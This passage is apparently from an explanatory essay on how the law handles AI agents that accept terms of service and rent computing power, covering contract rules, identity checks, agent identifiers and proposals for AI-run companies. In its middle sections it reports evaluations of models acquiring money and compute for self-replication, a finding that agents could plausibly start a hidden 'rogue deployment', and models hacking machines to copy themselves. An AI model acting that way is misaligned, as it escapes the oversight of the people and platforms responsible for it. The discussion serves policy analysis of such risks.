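A requirement that people be able to read the terms would still be useful where two programs exchange them only as code. To bind its customers, a platform would have to publish a readable version, so an auditor or insurer could later find out what a company's agents had agreed to. A legislature could go further and require a pause long enough for somebody to read the terms. That would amount to requiring human approval, and users would lose much of the speed they wanted from the agent.

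### What disappears with the contract

Treating an agent's acceptance of terms as invalid wouldn't stop the agent from obtaining resources that require acceptance, so it is a less cautious choice than it appears. In Maya's case, the platform's software would still have opened the account, issued the key and started the machines, and a court would decide months later that there had never been a contract. Maya would owe at most a reasonable price for the benefit she got from the machines, which might be close to nothing.

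The platform would also lose its usage rules, which makes this a bad exchange for anyone worried about what agents might do with computing power. Hosting companies typically forbid customers to use rented machines for attacks, spam or fraud, and reserve the right to inspect and suspend accounts. Without a contract, the company could still switch off its own machines, and criminal and tort law would still apply, but it couldn't sue Maya for breaking a usage rule she never accepted.

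If agents' acceptance of terms were invalid, platforms would insist on a human at sign-up. That would also give users who wanted their agents to carry on alone a reason to let them pass as people. Cloudflare's arrangement avoids this, since the agent can do the rest openly once a human has accepted the terms. But accepting the terms doesn't mean the human supervises later rentals, because the agent can keep using its key long afterwards.

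Whichever rule applies, the platform can set its software to refuse a tenth machine. Desai and Riedl would combine such limits with explanations of what an agent is doing, so that users can correct or prevent its actions. Kolt wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible. The legal rule still matters because it affects who has a reason to build and pay for these safeguards.

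### Can models get accounts and computing power unaided?

So far, Maya has set the agent to work. An agent that could obtain resources on its own would be harder to supervise under any of the four rules, and researchers have tested parts of that ability.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes results from RepliBench, a set of 20 tests from 2025. The tests cover skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing the identity checks financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud company. On 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

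The strongest models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto the machines and keeping access to them. This is a problem for anyone relying on the terms checkbox as a safeguard, because it appears when agents are obtaining money and computing power, which models learned to do first.

The tests were simplified versions of real tasks, and the institute thought the models of the time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without being noticed. For example, a model with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The institute also found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report covers two years of testing and models released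 up to October 2025. Newer models are considerably more capable, so the results are best treated as a record of earlier models.

Later work suggests the question is no longer hypothetical. The evaluation organisation METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. These companies can pay their bills, so if that happened, supervision would fail because nobody knew about the agents, not because the company lacked money.

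Some agents might acquire resources without ever being asked to accept terms. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes experiments by Palisade Research in which models broke into vulnerable machines and copied themselves onto them. Contract law doesn't address computing power that an agent takes without asking. Experts told Live Science that they worried more about criminals using AI agents to automate known attacks than about AI getting out of control on its own.

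For now, ordinary delegation probably matters more than either. The UK AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public tools that connect AI systems to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new tools let the AI system take actions, such as moving assets, instead of only reading data. RepliBench measures whether a model can get past obstacles, but businesses such as Cloudflare are removing many of those obstacles for agents acting for paying customers.

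### Who checks the customer?

US law requires banks to identify their customers, but it imposes no comparable general duty on cloud companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models with potentially dangerous uses. The identity checks originated in a 2021 executive order on foreign hackers who rented American servers. The department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025, so the proposed requirements were not binding. Even a final rule would have done little about Maya's agent if she lived in the United States, because the checks applied to foreign customers.

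Most identity checks for computing power are therefore commercial. A cloud company that takes a credit card benefits indirectly from the bank's check on the cardholder. In Cloudflare's scheme, Stripe vouches for the user, but Cloudflare also invites any other platform with signed-in users to do the same. The check is then only as good as that platform's own, so a company that sells a coding tool and knows its users only by their e-mail addresses can confirm little else about them.

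A good check would show the hosting company that the account is Maya's, but not whether software is using it, or which software. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for this purpose, alongside monitoring and activity logs. An identifier could accompany each request and show which agent sent it, who developed the agent and perhaps whom it acts for.

An identifier linking each agent to its principal would make some limits much more effective. If Maya's agent opened accounts with 20 providers and they shared the information, they could see that one principal was behind all the accounts and apply a single spending limit. A platform could also block one faulty agent without blocking the others. But an identifier wouldn't prove that Maya wanted ten machines, and someone who copied the software might be able to copy its identifier too unless the system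 was designed to prevent that.

Agent identifiers are mostly voluntary. The Internet Engineering Task Force has been working on a standard for automated visitors to sign their requests to websites, but its standards aren't law. No US federal statute appears to require an AI agent to identify itself to a platform, and Senator Warner's plan for a registry is still a draft. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. That rule may not help a platform when only software processes its sign-up form.

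Voluntary identifiers will spread only if agents that use them get something in return, and Amazon offered Perplexity nothing. Developers have a reason to identify their agents if a platform admits identified agents on reasonable terms, perhaps with a higher spending limit, but they have a reason to hide them if it bans all agents.

### Agents with nobody behind them

All four rules depend on there being a principal to find. If Maya closes her pottery business and forgets about the agent, it keeps running. Under the strict rule, she keeps paying for renewals until her card expires, because she started the agent. Under the authority rule, she could argue that her permission ended with the business. Either way, the payments eventually fail and the hosting company switches the machines off, so ordinary commercial self-interest serves as supervision, although it may take a while.

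The four rules do much less to help supervise an agent that can pay, because they work mainly by deciding who bears a loss. If the abandoned agent earns money from small online jobs and pays for its machines in advance, the hosting company has no unpaid bill and so no financial reason to ask who the customer is. Only an identity check, or a complaint about what the machines are doing, would lead anyone to look for a human.

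Deciding who is responsible for an agent's copies is harder still. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that the law has to identify which AI did something before it can decide who should answer for it, and that this is difficult when agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish. Suppose Maya's agent puts a copy of itself on one of the ten machines, the copy's instructions change, and the copy opens an account with another company. A court applying the strict rule might trace the new account back to Maya, because her agent made the copy. But she didn't deploy the copy, control it or benefit from it, and those are among the factors that UNCITRAL would use to identify the user under the Model Law. Her connection weakens with each further copy, until the main reason left for holding her responsible is to avoid concluding that nobody is.

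An agent might also act for a company that no human controls. Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already allows something close to this. A person sets up a limited liability company, signs an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a certain program decides, and then leaves the company. If the company survives, it is a legal person run by the program, and it can own accounts and make contracts.

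The last step is the doubtful one, because many state statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern thinks careful drafting can get around such rules, but critics doubt courts would allow it. Such a company would usually also need a registered agent, a person or firm that receives legal papers for it. The hosting company would therefore have a defendant with a name and address, though quite possibly no money.

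### Contracting in its own name

In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib summarise their proposal to give AI systems a legal identity through a new kind of company, the "A-corp". Humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make enforceable contracts, sue and be sued.

The state would give each A-corp a digital key, which its agents would use to identify themselves and to spend its money. A public register would list its human owners, and registration would be required in sensitive areas such as finance and healthcare. If Maya got her hosting through an A-corp, the hosting company would contract with the A-corp, check its key and seek payment from its assets.

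The proposal aims to connect agents to humans who can be held legally accountable, which the scholars compare with banks' identity checks, and to influence the agents themselves. An agent needs resources, above all computing power, whatever its goal. If those resources belong to a registered company, a court can take them away, so an agent that would lose them has a reason to behave. The agent holding the key would also have a reason to give other agents narrow permissions, because a careless one could cause the company to lose its assets.

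This last argument is the weakest part of the case. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps whose agents pursue conflicting goals to run out of resources, leaving those that have settled on "stable, aligned goals". But the agents in a surviving company need only be aligned with one another, and they could cooperate well on something its owners never wanted. This competition also favours companies that are good at getting and keeping resources, which is the behaviour a supervisor would most want to limit.

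The scholars also point out that when a Walmart employee goes rogue, the law can hold the employee liable directly and doesn't necessarily hold the shareholders liable. But the law often holds Walmart liable as well for what employees do in the course of their work. Maya gave the instruction, so she is more like the employer than a shareholder.

An A-corp could even make unpaid bills more common. If it gave its owners the usual limited liability and Maya put $500 into one, the hosting company might recover only $500 of the $14,400. The hosting company would probably then ask for a deposit or a personal guarantee, as lenders do with small companies, and a guarantee would bring Maya back into the contract. An A-corp helps most when there would otherwise be nobody to sue.

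Shruti Rajagopalan objects to legal personhood more generally, arguing in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) that it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". AI agents, however, can act without legal status and sometimes without any identifiable human in a position of responsibility. Personhood would give them legal status without providing a responsible human. That seems right for Maya's hosting company, since a name on a register is of little use unless the company can use it to find money or somebody who can stop the agent.

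In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) suggests why the pressure for some legal form may grow anyway. In one of his examples, a founder hands a start-up's work to several agents. One needs to buy market data and another needs to license an invention. If the data never arrives, somebody may have to sue. Agents would then be "consumers of law" in practice without having legal personhood. The contracts and lawsuits can be the founder's as long as the founder is around, but a problem arises if the founder has gone and the agents still have contracts to perform.

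Argentina has come closest to legislating. On May 29, 2026, its government sent Congress a bill that would allow companies run entirely by AI agents. The law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* explains that such companies would need no employees but would have to include "Automated" in their names. They could sign contracts and hold assets, and human shareholders would be optional (Stanciuc, 2026, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*).

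Even the most autonomous version of the company, which would record its structure on a blockchain, would need a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. If that liability covers only early debts, the promoter might owe nothing for ten machines that the company's agents rented a year later.

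President Milei defended the plan in the *Financial Times*. Days later, the historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked it, warning that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration would at least make them visible to the law and put their assets within its reach. They concede that the Argentine bill leaves out most of what their answer depends on. The bill makes a company pay for harm that its agents cause, but it has no register, keys or disclosure of owners to help a victim find the right company.

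The bill is not yet law. A Senate committee was debating it in August (La Prensa, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, 2026), and it was still a bill on October 2 (Abel, *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA*, 2026). Abel's site attributes the plan more to some politicians' and billionaires' fascination with technology than to any real business prospect. A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would also allow automated companies, but it has "human responsibility" in its title and provides for identifying a company's real owners.
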